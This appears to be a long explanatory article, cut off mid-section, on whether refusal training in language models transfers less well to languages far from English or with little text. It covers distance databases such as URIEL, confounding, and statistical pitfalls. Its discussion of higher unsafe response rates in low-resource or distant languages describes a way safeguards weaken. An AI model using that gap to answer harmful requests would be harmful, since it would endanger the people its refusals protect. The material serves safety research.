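# Does a language's distance from English predict how well refusal training transfers to it?

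## How distance between languages and transfer of refusal are measured

Large language models are trained to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples, but people use them in hundreds of languages. Refusal does carry over from English to other languages, though often incompletely. One hypothesis is that it transfers less well to languages that differ more from English in ancestry, grammar or vocabulary. A rival hypothesis is that it transfers less well to languages with less training text. To decide between them, researchers need to measure both linguistic distance and refusal, which is harder than it seems.

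Suppose a model that declines in English to help forge a doctor's prescription gets the same request in Swedish, Finnish and Swahili. Swedish is a Germanic language like English, while Finnish belongs to the unrelated Uralic family and Swahili to Niger-Congo. If ancestry determines how well refusal transfers, the model should refuse most reliably in Swedish and do about equally badly in Finnish and Swahili. If the amount of digital text in a language determines it, the model should refuse about as reliably in Finnish as in Swedish, since both have plenty, and least reliably in Swahili. All three languages normally use the same subject-verb-object order as English and are written in the Latin alphabet, so neither word order nor script could explain a difference among them.

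### How a model learns to refuse, and why in English

A developer first trains a language model to predict text from a very large set of documents, and at that point the model does not reliably decline any kind of request. It learns to refuse in a second stage. The developer trains it on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them, until such answers become likely. Then people, or another model standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Refusal here means any reply in which the model has understood the request and withholds the harmful content, whether the reply is a bare apology, an explanation or an offer of something safer.

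Refusal training is done mostly in English because most of the harmful-request collections, written policies and automatic judges are in English, and most annotators work in it. A team that wants these resources in Swahili has to find people who can write and grade the material. A model's aligned language is the one in which it received most of its safety or instruction training, usually English.

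### Four ways of being far from English

A language family is a group of languages that descend from a common ancestor, such as Indo-European (English, Russian, Hindi) or Niger-Congo (Swahili, Yoruba). Canonical word order is the usual order of subject, verb and object in a plain sentence, such as SVO in English and SOV in Japanese. Lexical similarity is how closely the words of two languages resemble each other in form, through common descent or borrowing. Script is the writing system. Safety papers often call all of these "typological distance", though the term properly covers only structural features such as word order. Two languages can match on one of the four and differ on another.

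| Pair | Family | Word order | Vocabulary | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Hindi | same | SVO, SOV | few words visibly alike | Latin, Devanagari |
| English, Vietnamese | different | both SVO | few words alike | both Latin |
| Hindi, Urdu | same | both SOV | everyday words largely the same | Devanagari, Perso-Arabic |
| Japanese, Mandarin | different | SOV, SVO | many words in common through borrowing | partly the same |

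The four measures also differ from one another in large datasets. *DistaLs* (van der Goot, Ploeger and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that collects many distance measures, and reports the correlations between them across all the language pairs with available data. Distance in the family tree correlated at 0.47 with distance between basic word lists and at 0.32 with distance in grammar. Script distance correlated at 0.11 with family distance and at 0.02 with grammar distance. So a study that reports an effect of "distance" has found an effect of the particular measure it used, and another measure might have given a different result.

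### URIEL and its six distances

Researchers usually measure the distance between languages with one of the measures from URIEL, a database that describes each language as a vector, or list of numbers. Littell, Mortensen and colleagues assembled it from existing reference works and described it in *URIEL and lang2vec* (2017); lang2vec is the tool that retrieves the numbers. The grammatical features come from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a second database of syntactic structures, and Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages whose prose descriptions the team text-mined for formulas such as "SVO" (subject-verb-object).

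Each property is recorded as a set of yes-or-no entries. Several of them cover word order. The first five listed in the *lang2vec* documentation on PyPI, the public archive of Python software, are SVO, SOV, VSO, VOS and OVS, and of these English has a 1 only for SVO. A language that normally uses both SVO and SOV gets a 1 for each. There are 103 entries for syntax, 28 for phonology (the patterns of a sound system) and 158 for inventory (which kinds of sound the language has). A separate vector records membership in each family and branch of Glottolog, a catalogue of language families. Another gives the distance from the language's location to 299 fixed points spread evenly over the globe.

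URIEL turns these vectors into six distances between any two languages, each from 0 to 1. The geographic distance uses location, and the genetic distance uses family membership. The syntactic, phonological and inventory distances each use one set of structural entries, and the featural distance combines all three sets. For example, the geographic distance between English and French is 0.00, the syntactic distance is 0.46 and the inventory distance is 0.48.

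The 2017 paper did not spell out how the vectors become distances, and two pieces of documentation disagree about it. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, worked backwards. They recomputed the distances between all 4,005 languages under each candidate formula and checked which one matched the published values. An angular formula reproduced 93% of the syntactic distances to two decimal places, against 24% for the cosine formula in lang2vec's documentation. The angular one is

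d(u, v) = (2/π) × arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) )

This is easy to do by hand for vectors of 0s and 1s. The product u·v is the number of features both languages have, and the lengths |u| and |v| are the square roots of the number of features each language has. The arccosine turns the ratio of u·v to |u||v| into an angle. Since no entry is negative, the angle never exceeds 90 degrees, or π/2 radians, so multiplying it by 2/π gives a distance between 0 and 1.

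Littell and colleagues print four syntax features for English, Kazakh and Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar. Adding the entries for SVO and SOV makes six. (An adposition is a word like "in" or "to", which some languages put after the noun.)

| Feature | English | Kazakh | Malagasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject before verb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Subject after verb | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adposition before noun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
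| Adposition after noun | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SVO | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SOV | 0 | 1 | 0 |

English and Kazakh share one feature, so u·v is 1. Each language has three features, so each vector has length √3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 1/3. That angle is about 70.5 degrees, or 0.78 of a right angle, so the distance is 0.78. English and Malagasy also share one feature, but Malagasy has only two, so the cosine is 1/(√3 × √2), or 0.41, and the distance is 0.73.

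By this measure, Kazakh is further from English than Malagasy is. Without the last two rows, SVO and SOV, both distances are 0.67. Those two entries are so closely related that they are nearly one fact entered twice. Real URIEL vectors have many such overlaps, which increase the measured distance between languages that differ on a cluster of related features.

### What is wrong with the distances

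URIEL's worst defect is missing data. Toossi and colleagues found that of its 4,005 languages, 43% have no syntax data, 73% have no phonology data, and 31% have no structural data of any kind. URIEL gives distances for these languages anyway. The method that best reproduces those distances replaces each missing value with 0, but fills a completely empty vector with 1s.

In the toy example, suppose a language matches English on all six features, but the reference works record only that it is SVO. Its true distance from English is 0, but filling the gaps with 0s makes the ratio 1/√3 and the distance 0.61. A language with no recorded features gets six 1s, which puts it exactly 0.50 from English whatever its grammar, and any two such languages are at distance 0 from each other. In URIEL, Croatian and Serbian have a featural distance of 0.90, although they are mutually intelligible.

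This matters for refusal because the languages with the thinnest records are mostly those with the least text. A URIEL distance therefore partly measures how well linguists have documented a language, and a correlation between that distance and unsafe answers could reflect data volume instead. Safety studies mostly test languages with millions of speakers, whose records tend to be fuller, so the damage there is probably smaller than the 31% suggests. But the problem also affects Croatian and Serbian, which are not obscure languages.

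URIEL also offers a set of vectors in which an algorithm has guessed the missing values from related, nearby and similar languages. Littell and colleagues report that the guesses are 93% accurate. They give the example of Slovak, which had no syntax data in URIEL but is surely much like Czech. The guesses are sensible, but when gaps are filled from related languages, grammatical distance partly measures distance between families, which makes it harder to tell which of the two a study has detected.

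*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) extends the database and fixes some of these problems. It adds five more databases, including Grambank, which covers the grammar of about 2,500 languages, and features for morphology, the way a language builds words out of parts. The number of languages with real data behind their featural distance rose from 2,724 to 4,366. URIEL+ computes distances on request instead of storing them and lets the user choose the features and formula. It gives no distance for two languages with no recorded features in common unless the user first has it fill in missing values, for which it offers three methods. In a test that hid a fifth of the known values, the best method recovered 89% correctly, compared with 80% for a baseline that used averages. Each distance also comes with confidence scores for the amount of missing data, the agreement among sources and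 the quality of the filled-in values. The distance between Croatian and Serbian is now 0.00 in grammar, and URIEL+ gives no figure for phonology because there is too little data.

URIEL+ is missing 87% of its values before any are filled in. Its featural distance now relies heavily on grammar, with 607 features for syntax and morphology against 193 for sounds, and it still has no information on scripts. Khan and colleagues also compared the URIEL and URIEL+ distances with a measure that linguists had built by hand for twenty pairs of Central and South American languages. The rank correlation was −0.05 for URIEL and 0.19 for URIEL+. The improvement was not statistically significant, and 0.19 is still weak.

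### The flattened family tree and the 2025 recalibration

The genetic distance is also flawed, because URIEL and URIEL+ reduce the family tree to a list of memberships that all count equally. Ng, Khan and colleagues (2025) object in *Modality Matching Matters* that this gives the close tie between German and English, both Germanic, the same weight as the much looser tie between German and Hindi, which are related only as Indo-European languages.

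The two distances are still not equal, because German and English share Indo-European as well as Germanic. The 2017 paper prints a five-entry extract of the family vectors, which is enough to run the formula. English has Indo-European, Germanic and West Germanic; Swedish has Indo-European, Germanic and North Germanic; French has Indo-European and Romance. The distance from English is 0.54 for Swedish and 0.73 for French, which is the right order. The spacing, however, depends on how many branches Glottolog records. If it recorded two more intermediate branches above French, French would move to 0.81 without any change in the language. Any language outside Indo-European shares no membership with English and has a distance of exactly 1, so Finnish and Swahili are equally and maximally distant. In the case of the forged prescription, genetic distance can therefore only separate Swedish from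 the other two.

Ng and colleagues represented languages differently for each kind of distance. For geography, they represented each language as a distribution of speakers over countries, whereas URIEL uses a single point (near London for English). The distance is the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other. For ancestry, they placed the whole Glottolog tree in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches in a tree does. Close relatives end up close together, and the distance between two languages reflects how deep in the tree they split. For structure, they grouped correlated features into 325 clusters, so that SVO and SOV no longer count as independent facts. The composite distance is a plain average of the three.

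They tested the recalibrated composite distances with LangRank, a program that uses language distances to pick the best training language for a given target language. The score was the performance lost by training on LangRank's first choice instead of the best language. The composite lowered this loss on seven of nine benchmarks. The loss fell from 30.0% to 25.6% on entity linking (matching names in a text to entries in a knowledge base) and from 6.2% to 3.5% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It rose slightly on one parsing benchmark, and from 38.1% to 46.7% on Taxi1500, a topic-classification task with 799 target languages, most of them low-resource. So the composite predicted transfer better on most of these tasks, but clearly worse on Taxi1500, which covers the most low-resource languages, where refusal is most in doubt.

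The nine benchmarks also pose a different problem from refusal. LangRank compares possible source languages for a fixed target, whereas with refusal the source is nearly always English and the targets vary. None of the nine concerns safety, and Ng and colleagues warn that their representations may not carry over to tasks they did not study.

### Distance between vocabularies

URIEL doesn't measure vocabulary, so researchers use word lists, which give the words for the same few dozen basic meanings ("water", "hand", "two") in every language, transcribed by sound. The largest collection is *The ASJP Database*, from the Automated Similarity Judgment Program. The current version (Wichmann, Holman and colleagues, 2025) has 11,540 lists of up to 40 items and covers 6,135 languages.

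*Automated Classification of the World's Languages* (Brown, Holman and colleagues, 2008) used an early version of the method, which counted the share of meanings for which a program judged two languages' words to sound alike. The later method counts the fewest single-sound insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into the other, divides by the length of the longer word, and averages over the list. For example, using ordinary spelling instead of sounds, English "water" becomes Swedish "vatten" in three steps, and the longer word has six letters, so the distance is 0.50. Finnish "vesi" takes five steps and the longer word has five letters, so the distance is 1. Swahili "maji" takes four steps, a distance of 0.80, because both words happen to have "a" as their second letter.

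That coincidence makes Swahili look closer to English than Finnish is. To correct for this, the full ASJP method divides the result by the average distance between words of *different* meaning in the two languages, which estimates how similar their words would be by chance alone. The word lists also miss much of the vocabulary that English took from French and Latin, or Swahili from Arabic, because historical linguists prefer basic words, which are less often borrowed. Those loanwords are common in the text that language models process.

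### Measuring refusal and its transfer

Researchers usually measure refusal by the unsafe response rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Papers also call it attack success rate, jailbreak success rate or compliance rate. Researchers typically translate a fixed set of English requests, collect the replies and have a person or another model judge them. Errors in translating the requests or replies can shift the rate, and these errors are more common in languages with little data.

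A low unsafe response rate need not mean that the model refused, because it may also have misread the request, drifted off topic, or produced broken text. In an invented example, a model receives 100 harmful requests in Finnish and 100 in Swahili. In Finnish it refuses 90 and answers 10. In Swahili it refuses 50, answers 10, and gives 40 replies that miss the point. The unsafe response rate is 10% in both languages, but among the requests the model evidently understood, it answered 10% in Finnish and 17% in Swahili. A model that understood Swahili better might turn some of those 40 failures into unsafe answers, which would raise the rate. A study can guard against mistaking such failures for refusals by reporting the three outcomes separately and by testing the model on harmless questions in the same language. The harmless questions also show whether a model scores well only because it refuses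 everything.

Safety transfer is the extent to which refusal learned in one language appears in another. The cheaper way to estimate it is to compare unsafe response rates across languages in a finished model. The trouble is that developers seldom publish how much safety data each language received, so a low rate in Finnish may reflect training in Finnish and no transfer at all. The cleaner way is to measure every language before and after safety training in English alone. If that training cuts the rate in English from 60% to 5%, and in Swahili from 60% to 27%, then Swahili got 33 of the 55 points, or three-fifths of the effect. (These figures are invented too.)

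These comparisons also need a measure of each language's resource level, meaning how much text, data and tooling exists for it. Many papers sort languages into high, medium and low. The most common finer scale comes from Joshi and colleagues (2020), who ranked languages in six classes, 0 to 5, by the amount of raw text and annotated datasets available. Ng and colleagues count classes 0 to 2 as low-resource. The classes are a proxy for how much of each language is in a given model's training data, which is what should matter but which developers rarely disclose. Languages closer to English don't always have more resources. West Frisian, spoken in the north of the Netherlands, is one of the closest living relatives of English, and van der Goot and colleagues list it in class 1, with 57,000 Wikipedia articles. Danish, a Germanic language less closely related to English, is in class 3 with 309,000.

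## Why distance might matter, and why it is hard to separate from data volume

Distance from English could correlate with unsafe answers for several reasons. A language can differ from English in vocabulary, grammar or ancestry, and each difference would affect refusal through its own mechanism. These mechanisms would produce different rankings of languages by rate of unsafe answers.

### Shared word pieces

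A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Languages with similar spelling share many tokens, such as "actor" in English and Spanish. If safety training links refusal to particular English tokens, refusal should carry over to languages that use them, and the unsafe response rate should rise as lexical similarity to English falls. The rate should be highest for languages in other scripts, such as Hindi in Devanagari, which share almost no tokens with English.

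This mechanism works only if refusal depends partly on wording, and in English it does. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models to refuse with a stock apology, an explanation, or both, then tested them on harmless questions containing alarming words, such as one about blowing up a balloon. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the questions in one such test set after training on both parts. After training on explanations alone, it answered 71% and still complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests. Kim and Kim conclude that stock apologies make models rely on superficial cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes refusals of harmless requests to harmless phrases they share with the harmful training examples. A request in Yoruba contains few of these English cues, so it should set off refusal less often.

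Shared tokens help models transfer ordinary skills between languages. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 small models, each on English and one other language, and varied only which tokens the two languages had in common. They taught each model, in English, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the other language, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. Accuracy in Spanish was 75% with the natural overlap and 43% with none, and in Arabic it was 61% and 33%. The tokens that helped most in Arabic and Chinese were often English words mixed into the text, which basic word lists leave out. None of these models had refusal training.

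Token overlap is therefore a better measure of this mechanism than a word list, but it partly measures data volume too. The simplest version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct tokens found in both languages by the number found in either. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) warns that unequal amounts of text bias the index. Suppose an English collection contains 50,000 distinct tokens and a smaller Swahili collection contains 5,000. Even if every Swahili token also occurs in the English text, the index is only 0.10. Researchers can avoid this by sampling equal amounts of text from each language.

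### Shared meaning

A model may also represent sentences with the same meaning in much the same way, whatever their language. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes this and supports it with experiments on several languages. If safety training teaches the model to refuse based on this shared representation, a language's form stops mattering once the model knows the language well, and refusal should depend mostly on data volume. Refusal weakens with somewhat less text, but with very little text the model cannot understand the request well enough to give a harmful answer, so the unsafe response rate may fall again.

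Comprehension follows data volume. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) had five models read the same articles in different languages and answer the same questions in English. Scores were about 17% lower on average when the article was in one of 16 other languages than when it was in English. The loss was larger in languages with a lower resource class (a rank correlation of −0.59). Neither a non-Latin script nor the lack of any known relative had a conclusive association with the size of the loss. The loss was smaller for Swahili than for Portuguese, which has far more text, so resource class leaves a good deal unexplained.

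Some evidence suggests that refusal itself is shared across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that an internal pattern governing refusal in English also works in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which come from two language families. However, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) note in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* that training a model to produce less toxic text carries over well to other languages while refusal training does not, and they list the reason as an open question. If transfer depended only on how well a model understands a language, both kinds of training should carry over about equally. Representations may also be shared more for some tasks than for others. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) used a fairly simple task to study how shared representations emerge during training, and cautions that they may behave differently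 in open-ended generation, such as refusing or answering a request.

### Grammar and word order

The harm in a request often lies in the relation between a verb and its object, such as "forge" and "prescription". English puts the verb before its object, while Hindi, Japanese and Turkish put it after. A model that learned to spot harmful requests from English sentences might spot them less reliably in the other order. If so, refusal should be weaker in those three languages than in Vietnamese, Swahili and Finnish, which share English's word order. This should hold even though Hindi is related to English and the languages in the second group are not.

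Models use sentence patterns as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that models associate particular patterns with particular topics, and that this association can override meaning and affect refusal. But the differences in sentence patterns between real languages may be too mild to matter much. *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023), a review, reports that reversing or scrambling the words of a sentence harms transfer considerably more than rearranging them into the order of another language.

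### A well-covered relative

Catalan has much less text than English, but it closely resembles Spanish, which has plenty. A model can use what it learned from Spanish when it reads Catalan. In that case, the useful measure is a language's distance from its closest relative with plenty of text, and distance from English matters only when that relative is English.

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, gave three models short comprehension questions in twelve languages. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time in Catalan and 82% in English. All three models were more accurate in languages closer to Spanish. Closeness to English had a much weaker effect, which was slightly negative in GPT-4o. The link with Spanish is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose Spanish as a reference point after seeing that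 models did best in it. Two of the other eleven languages, Catalan and Italian, are also Romance, so languages close to Spanish were likely to have high scores too.

Azerbaijani and Georgian would make a better test. Neither is related to English, so both are at the maximum genetic distance from it. Azerbaijani is close to Turkish, which has a lot of text, and Georgian has no large relative. If the model was trained on about as much text in each, genetic distance from English predicts no difference in transfer between them, while distance to the nearest well-covered relative predicts better transfer to Azerbaijani.

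For refusal, though, a related language can help or hurt. If the model refuses reliably in Turkish, it may do the same in Azerbaijani. If it understands Turkish well but refuses unreliably in it, Turkish mainly improves its understanding of Azerbaijani, and it may give unsafe answers where it would otherwise have given confused ones.

### Confounding, in an invented example

Most languages close to English, such as Dutch, German and Swedish, have plenty of text, and most languages with very little text are far from English. Data volume is therefore a confounder, a variable connected to both the suspected cause (distance) and the outcome (refusal transfer), which can make them correlate even if neither affects the other.

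In the following invented example, a model receives 1,000 harmful requests in each of twelve languages, four at each resource level.

| Resource level | Distance from English | Unsafe response rate | Mean distance | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 4%, 7%, 3%, 6% | 0.4 | 5% |
| Medium | 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 13%, 10%, 14%, 11% | 0.6 | 12% |
| Low | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 24%, 20%, 20%, 24% | 0.8 | 22% |

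Across all twelve languages, the best-fitting line rises by 2.2 percentage points for each 0.1 of distance. The correlation is 0.69, and a correlation that strong would occur by chance about once in 80 times. Within each resource level, however, the line is exactly flat. Distance seems to matter only because the low-resource languages are both further from English and less safe.

We can see this because the high-resource and low-resource languages overlap in their distance from English. One high-resource language with a rate of 6% and one low-resource language with a rate of 24% both lie 0.6 from English. If every low-resource language were further away than every high-resource one, no analysis of the twelve numbers could separate the effect of distance from that of data volume without assuming something about the shape of the relationship.

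Resource level is also connected to how much safety training a language has received. Yong and colleagues examined 24 highly ranked models with published reports from their developers. Twenty supported many languages, but the reports described safety training and testing in several languages for only five. The Llama 3 report includes safety tests for eight languages, six of them high-resource. A low unsafe response rate in German might therefore come from the volume of German text, from German's closeness to English, or from safety training in German.

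### Collinearity and imperfect controls

Instead of sorting languages into levels, researchers often fit a regression, which estimates the effect of distance with data volume held constant. When distance and data volume move together, few languages show what happens when only one of them changes, and both estimates become uncertain. Statisticians call this collinearity and measure it with the variance inflation factor:

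VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in one predictor that the other predictors account for. With two predictors, it is the square of their correlation. The overlap multiplies the variance of the estimate by the VIF, and the standard error by the square root of the VIF.

Measures of distance also overlap with one another. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, report a correlation of 0.87 between lexical similarity and relatedness in the family tree. This gives an R² of 0.76 and a VIF of 4.1, which doubles the standard error. Separating vocabulary from family would therefore take about four times as many languages as it would if the two were unrelated. In the invented example, resource level accounts for 52% of the variation in distance, which gives a VIF of 2.1. With only ten languages,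 even a doubled standard error can hide a large effect, although textbooks often call a VIF below 5 or 10 acceptable.

Dropping data volume from the regression would bring the VIF down to 1 and make the estimate for distance look precise, but the estimate would be wrong because it would include whatever effect data volume has.

Even a regression that includes both distance and data volume can go wrong, because resource classes and article counts are only proxies for the text a model has seen. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that controlling for an imperfectly measured variable often produces false findings, and that the problem is worst in large samples. *Dangers of residual confounding*, a study of cognitive ability, social background and education, gives the same explanation for associations it found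 after adjustment.

An imprecise proxy for the amount of text can make distance seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose that one standard deviation more text lowers the unsafe response rate by 10 points and that distance has no effect. Suppose also that distance has a correlation of −0.7 with the true amount of text, and that half of the variation in the proxy is random error. In a regression on distance and the proxy, the estimated rate will rise by 4.6 points for each standard deviation of distance and fall by 4.8 points for each standard deviation of the proxy. Distance will look about as important as data, and testing more languages will only make the false effect more statistically significant.

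The outcome can also be harder to measure in distant languages. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained classifiers on the internal activations of a small multilingual model to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The classifiers transferred worse between more distant languages (a correlation of −0.66). But classifiers trained and tested in the same language did no better than guessing in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most distant of the seventeen languages. Leaving these four out weakened the correlation to −0.47. It also narrowed the range of distances, which weakens a correlation by itself, so Rahbar could not say how much of the pattern came from the faulty classifiers. Refusal studies face a similar risk if translations and automatic judgments are less accurate in distant languages.

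### Ten languages are ten data points

A study that sends 1,000 requests in each of ten languages can estimate the unsafe response rate in each language precisely, but it has only ten data points for relating that rate to distance from English. With ten points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The standard correction uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that lies between languages. If it is ρ and there are m answers per language, the effective number of independent answers is

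n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number. With 10,000 answers, 1,000 per language and ρ = 0.05, this is 196. A million requests per language would raise it only to 200, while doubling the number of languages would double it.

Ignoring this makes results look much more certain than they are. In the invented example, treating all 12,000 answers as independent gives a test statistic of about 16 for distance, where 2 is the usual threshold. Treating the twelve languages as the units gives about 3. Moskvina and colleagues had about 5,000 answers per language from each model, and their regression allowed for differences between questions but not between languages. It gave a test statistic of −36 for distance from Spanish in GPT-4o's answers, although it estimated five effects from only twelve languages. The pattern may be real, but the size of that statistic mostly reflects how often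 the team repeated the questions.

Rahbar shows how much the choice of statistical unit can change a result. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of seventeen languages, Rahbar altered the model's activations using one language and measured the effect on its grammatical preferences in the other. The benefit appeared to shrink with distance. Treating the pairs as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006, but shuffling the language labels, which treats the seventeen languages as the units, gave 0.155.

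### Galton's problem

Even ten languages may amount to fewer than ten independent observations. Francis Galton raised this problem in 1888, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across many societies. As *Parasites and politics* puts Galton's point, when societies inherit a custom from the same ancestors, their cases are duplicate copies of one original. *From Text to Thought* gives the example of Italy and Spain, which studies often count as independent although 80% of their vocabularies overlap. It also describes a widely cited link between disease prevalence and political conservatism that is no longer statistically significant after controlling for language family and region.

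Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, French and Catalan share an ancestor, a script, word order and much of their vocabulary, so reliable refusal in all five is closer to one observation than to five. The results are also dependent because the model uses what it learned from one language when it processes another.

Controlling for language family only partly solves the problem, because unrelated neighbouring languages also come to resemble each other. Hindi and Tamil belong to different families, but both are spoken in India and put the verb last. According to *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, two traits with no causal connection are likely to correlate much more strongly when they spread geographically than when they change at random.

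### Designs that could separate them

The most useful languages to test are exceptions to the usual pattern, such as West Frisian, which is close to English but has little text, and Japanese, which is far from English but has plenty. Refusal should be more reliable in West Frisian if distance matters most, and in Japanese if data volume does. But because English is itself a well-covered language, West Frisian can't show whether closeness to English matters or closeness to any large relative. Pairs such as Azerbaijani and Georgian can isolate the effect of having a large relative, but not the effect of distance from English.

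Comparing languages within one resource level removes much of the effect of data volume. However, data volume can still vary widely within a level, and the amount of safety training in each language remains unknown. Each group also contains few languages, so finding no effect of distance may only mean that the study was too small.

Another method compares sister languages, as *Population Size and the Rate of Language Evolution* did to study how fast languages gain and lose words. Sister languages are each other's closest relatives in the sample, so any difference between them arose after they split. Danish and Faroese, for example, are both North Germanic and about equally far from English, but Danish has far more text. Such pairs can isolate the effect of data volume, but they cannot show much about distance, which barely varies within a pair. They may also understate the effect of data,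 because training on Danish text can improve the model's Faroese.

To study distance itself, a researcher can take one language from each family. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* used this approach to test whether speakers of languages that mark the future strongly in their grammar save less money. The link appeared in 99% of repeated samples in which each language came from a different family. Sampling this way controls for inherited similarity, but researchers still have to control for data volume separately. It also discards most of the languages, and few families outside Indo-European have several members that current models handle well.

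Researchers can avoid comparing different languages by altering one feature of a single language. For example, they might move the verb to the end of English sentences, which changes the word order but not the vocabulary or the amount of text. Kallini and colleagues did the equivalent for vocabulary by comparing models that had read the same text with different sets of shared tokens. These experiments can show that a feature can affect transfer, but not how much it matters among real languages, which differ in many features at once. To study refusal this way, researchers would also have to train models from scratch and then give them safety training, and models small enough for that may not refuse as large ones do.

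Measuring refusal before and after English-only safety training removes the uncertainty about safety data, but languages still differ in how much ordinary text the model was trained on. Researchers could vary that amount too, by adding text in one language in steps and measuring refusal after each. If refusal improved with each step, that would show that data volume has a causal effect. If a gap remained between two languages after equal amounts of text, it could come from distance, but also from poorer translations or from one language benefiting more from training text in a related language.

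## What predicts transfer on ordinary language tasks

The idea that refusal weakens with distance from English comes from research on harmless tasks. Since 2019, researchers have trained models on a task in one language, tested them in others, and compared the scores with URIEL distances. Models usually do better in languages closer to the one used for training on the task, but the size of the effect varies widely between tasks. On tasks that require understanding a text, the amount of target-language text in the model's training data seems to matter about as much as distance.

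Most of these studies measure zero-shot transfer. Researchers take a model pretrained on unlabelled text in many languages, train it on labelled examples in only one language, and test it in another. Some tasks concern the form of a sentence, such as part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on) and parsing (identifying which words depend on which). Others concern meaning, such as inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and question answering. Named entity recognition (finding the names of people and places) is harder to classify, but researchers usually group it with tagging and parsing.

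The best-known results are several years old and come from models such as Multilingual BERT and XLM-R, which learned by filling in missing words. These models are much smaller than current chatbots and can't hold a conversation.

### Word overlap and word order in Multilingual BERT

Multilingual BERT was trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, without labels showing which sentences were translations. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) trained it to tag parts of speech in one language and tested it in others, using 41 languages. After training in Urdu, it tagged Hindi with 91% accuracy, although the two use different scripts. After training in English, it reached 87% in Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic, but only 49% in Japanese.

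Pires and colleagues tested entity recognition in 16 languages and confirmed that multilingual BERT was not just recognising word pieces it had seen in training. It scored between 40% and 70% even on pairs of languages with almost no word pieces in common. A version of BERT pretrained only on English scored close to zero on languages in other scripts.

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, removed the word-piece overlap. They trained bilingual models on English and either Spanish, Hindi or Russian, then repeated the training with "Fake-English" in place of English. They made Fake-English by swapping every English character for one that appears in no other Wikipedia text, so it has English grammar but shares no word pieces with any real language. Inference accuracy fell by only 1.4 points in Spanish, 0.7 in Russian and 0.5 in Hindi.

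This conflicts with the 2025 experiment by Kallini and colleagues, in which removing the shared tokens lowered Spanish accuracy far more. In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) altered the script, word order and syntax of four languages, and found that a lack of shared word pieces hurts transfer significantly when the languages also differ in word order. Word order can't explain the conflict, because it is mostly the same in English and Spanish. The importance of shared tokens probably depends on how the model was built and trained, so neither of the conflicting results is a safe guide to refusal in a current model.

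K and colleagues then tested the effect of word order by randomly swapping word pieces in the models' pretraining text. The table gives the scores with no swapping and with the most swapping. Random guessing gets about 33% on inference.

| Test language | Inference, normal order | Inference, scrambled | Entity recognition, normal order | Entity recognition, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71% | 63% | 63% | 39% |
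| Russian | 66% | 54% | 54% | 16% |
| Hindi | 60% | 43% | 63% | 3% |

Performance fell far more on entity recognition than on inference. But in Hindi, inference still lost more than 60% of its margin over guessing, so inference, a task about meaning, also depended on word order.

Scrambling is also a much harsher change than any difference between real languages. *Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multi-lingual Language Representation Model* (2019) tests a milder change, moving the object before the verb in the English training sentences. Question answering improved in Korean and got worse in English and Chinese, but the changes were very small. However, *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) compares the word order of translated sentences directly and suggests that inference may transfer better between languages with similar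 order.

Pires and colleagues grouped languages into SVO and SOV in their tagging results, a natural precedent for safety papers looking for an effect of word order.

| Trained on | Tested on SVO languages | Tested on SOV languages |
|---|---|---|
| SVO languages | 82% | 67% |
| SOV languages | 64% | 64% |

Pires and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between languages with the same word order, but their figures support this only for SVO languages. Models trained on SOV languages did equally well on SVO and SOV languages, and they did worse on SOV languages than models trained on SVO languages. Galton's problem applies here too, because relatedness may explain the 82% accuracy for transfer between SVO languages. Of the 24 SVO languages, 19 are Indo-European, while the ten SOV languages come from six families.

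### Tasks about form and tasks about meaning

Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues' *From Zero to Hero* (2020) is the most useful older study for thinking about refusal because English was always the source and the target languages varied. They trained Multilingual BERT and XLM-R on five tasks in English and tested them in 11 to 14 other languages per task. They then correlated the scores with each language's URIEL similarity to English and with how much text in that language the model was pretrained on. The table gives the correlations for Multilingual BERT first and XLM-R second.

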